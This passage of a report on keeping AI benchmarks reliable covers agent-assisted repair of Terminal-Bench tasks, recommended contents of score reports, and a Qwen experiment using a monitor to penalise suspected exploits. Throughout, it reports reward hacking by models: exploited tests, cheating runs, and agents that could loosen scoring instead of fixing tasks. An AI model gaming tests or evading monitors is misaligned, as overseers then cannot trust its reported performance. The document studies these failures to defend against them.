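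Anthropic also found that one of its offline monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, so evaluators need to test monitors before relying on them.

### Keeping a benchmark in repair

A benchmark can become faulty after release because its tasks may depend on software packages and websites that change. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the maintenance process behind Terminal-Bench 2.1, in which models propose repairs and people approve them.

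One agent gathers a task's files, past transcripts and user complaints. A second looks for a defect and drafts a repair. A third challenges the diagnosis and runs the reference solution to see whether it still passes. The system can attempt a repair up to five times. It can't change the benchmark itself, but it produces a list of proposed edits for the maintainers to accept or reject.

The maintainers repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. More than half of these had instructions that did not match their tests. Twelve had broken because something outside the task had changed, and others allowed too little memory, disk space or time. Some tasks had more than one fault.

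The system flagged 35 tasks, of which 20 were on the final list of repairs, a precision of 57.1 percent. It missed eight other tasks on the list, giving a recall of 71.4 percent. Maintainers who read only the flagged tasks would have read 54 fewer tasks but left those eight unrepaired. These figures may overstate the system's accuracy, because it had helped to produce the list.

A test on another collection, Harbor-Index, avoids some of this problem because people reviewed all 34 sampled tasks, including those the system had not flagged. They confirmed 12 of its 14 flags. They also found faults it had missed, such as a wrong reference answer, a grader whose results varied between runs and a question with two plausible answers.

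The repairs changed the 19 agents' scores by up to 12 percentage points, but no agent moved more than three places in the ranking. Most of the change came from five tasks where the old tests had rejected correct solutions.

This process is better at finding tests that reject correct work than tests that accept wrong work. Rerunning a reference solution can reveal the first kind, but it never shows whether a test would also accept a wrong solution. The maintainers made some tasks stricter, but Rajan later found that version 2.1 still had the flaws that had let four wrong solutions pass. To find such flaws, the process would need to add an attacker that tries to pass the tests with wrong solutions, alongside the agents that look for defects.

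Automatic maintenance also needs limits on what the agent may edit. *SiliconBench* (2026), which measures how well desktop computers run language models, lets a Claude Code agent update software and propose fixes. The agent may change the code that connects the benchmark to each program, but only the maintainers control the tasks and the scoring. An agent that could edit the scoring might make a failing task easier to pass instead of fixing the problem.

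### What a score report should state

A benchmark score depends on choices that readers often can't see. NIST recounts that CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. CAISI discovered the difference only by reading their transcripts. Public transcripts also let people measure how much the leak in SWE-bench's git history had affected its leaderboard. If an evaluator can't publish all its transcripts, NIST suggests releasing a representative sample, or at least the test settings and review method.

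The evidence points to a short list of things that a report should include.

| What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Version of the benchmark | Repairs to Terminal-Bench moved some scores by up to 12 points |
| Agent software and time limit | Changing the software moved GPT-5.4's score by about 20 points, and a longer time limit removed most of that gap |
| Network access and rules in the prompt | Both affect which shortcuts are available and whether using them breaks a rule |
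| Number of runs, and whether the score is an average or the best | One exploit in 30 runs can produce the best score |
| For a hackability rate, the attacker, its attempts and what it could read | On the same 49 tasks, the rate was 22.4% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 57.8% with Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| Results with and without cheating | METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ran from 11.3 to more than 270 hours |
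| How people and models searched for cheating | A low rate may only mean that nobody looked hard |

An experiment by Alibaba's Qwen team shows why a single pass rate is not enough. In *The Verification Horizon*, the team trained one version of a model with tests alone and another with tests plus a monitor that reduced the reward for suspected exploits, such as looking up the original fix. The team then split the passes on three benchmarks into those the monitor flagged and those it did not, which the total pass rate counts together.

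| Benchmark | Training | Unflagged passes | Flagged passes | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Tests only | 36.5% | 41.4% | 77.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | With monitor | 65.0% | 0.7% | 65.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Tests only | 50.7% | 23.8% | 74.5% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | With monitor | 66.3% | 0.8% | 67.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Tests only | 33.4% | 20.6% | 54.0% |
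| SWE-bench Pro | With monitor | 50.3% | 0.1% | 50.4% |

The monitor lowered the model's total pass rate on every benchmark but greatly increased its unflagged passes. However, unflagged passes may understate what the first version could do, because it might have been able to solve some of the flagged tasks honestly. The second version had trained against the same monitor that measured it, so a different monitor might find exploits that this one missed.

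Evaluators must also decide what to do with runs that break the rules. NIST suggests discarding such runs if they are rare and automatically marking them as failures if they are common. If models cheat on the hardest tasks, discarding those runs removes the hardest tasks from the average, so evaluators should report how many runs they discarded and from which tasks.

### Should people or execution decide?

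Anthropic, CAISI and Terminal-Bench all use automatic systems to flag cases and leave the decisions to people. Rajan and Zeng and colleagues run suspected exploits and proposed repairs wherever they can, and count them only if they behave as expected.

Human reviewers are useful because deciding what a task requires takes judgement. Buchanan and colleagues found that some proposed repairs to Terminal-Bench treated only the symptom, for example by loosening a pattern the test searched for. A person who knows the purpose of the task can see that this leaves the fault in place. But people are slow and make mistakes, as Anthropic's backlog before the freeze and its wrongly dismissed flags showed.

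Execution is easy to repeat and answers questions that models often get wrong. When Rajan's LLM judge predicted that a new test would block an exploit, it was right only about half the time, and running the test showed whether it did. In Buchanan and colleagues' study, low-cost models often disagreed about which tasks had broken since release, but rerunning the reference solutions found the broken ones. But execution needs a reference answer to compare with, and if that answer is wrong, as in one Harbor-Index task, running it only confirms the mistake. Someone also has to decide which differences matter, such as how large an error a scientific map may contain.

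*The Verification Horizon* argues that no single kind of reward is enough. It judges verifiers by whether they scale to large training runs, whether they reflect what users want, and whether they remain reliable as the model learns to exploit them.

| Verifier | Cheap at scale | Reflects what users want | Holds up against exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Yes | Only in part | Fairly well |
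| LLM judges | Yes | Yes | No |
| Human experts | No | Yes | Yes |

The last column overstates how reliable these checks are. In the Qwen team's own experiment, unit tests accepted all of the first model's passes on SWE-bench Verified, but more than half involved a suspected exploit. Human experts can fail too. The students in Wen and colleagues' study approved 48 percent of wrong programs after the model had trained on simple tests.

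The Qwen team combines verifiers and keeps rebuilding them as models improve. For web pages, it first used a judge that read the code and looked at screenshots, but the model learned to write longer and longer code. A newer judge operates the page in a browser and scores what happens, which stopped the growth in length. For everyday programming, the team took its signal from engineers' replies to a coding assistant. This takes no extra review time, but only 3.5 percent of the replies after the first request were positive and 20 percent were negative, so most were not clearly either. Another model also had to interpret the replies.

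The argument is plausible, but the paper tests each verifier on a different type of task and doesn't compare a full combination with the best single verifier on the same work. Continually rebuilding verifiers also takes a lot of effort, because somebody has to notice when the old one has stopped working.

Using execution to confirm some flags can make the rest harder for people to review. The monitor at the invented company from earlier raised 260 flags, 80 of them correct. Suppose an attacker confirms 60 of the 80 by running an exploit, and those environments go straight to repair. A failed attack doesn't prove that an environment is sound, so people still have to read the other 200 flags, of which only 20 are correct. They have less to read, but the share of correct flags has fallen from 31 to 10 percent, which gives reviewers more reason to expect a false alarm. The company could measure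 how often they dismiss correct flags by adding environments with known flaws to the queue, much as OpenAI planted bugs to test its contractors.

Developers can dismiss some flags by running the task, without human review. If a monitor flags a task as impossible, one honest solution proves the flag wrong. No single run can disprove a flag that says a task is hackable, so developers should spend most of their reviewers' time on those flags.
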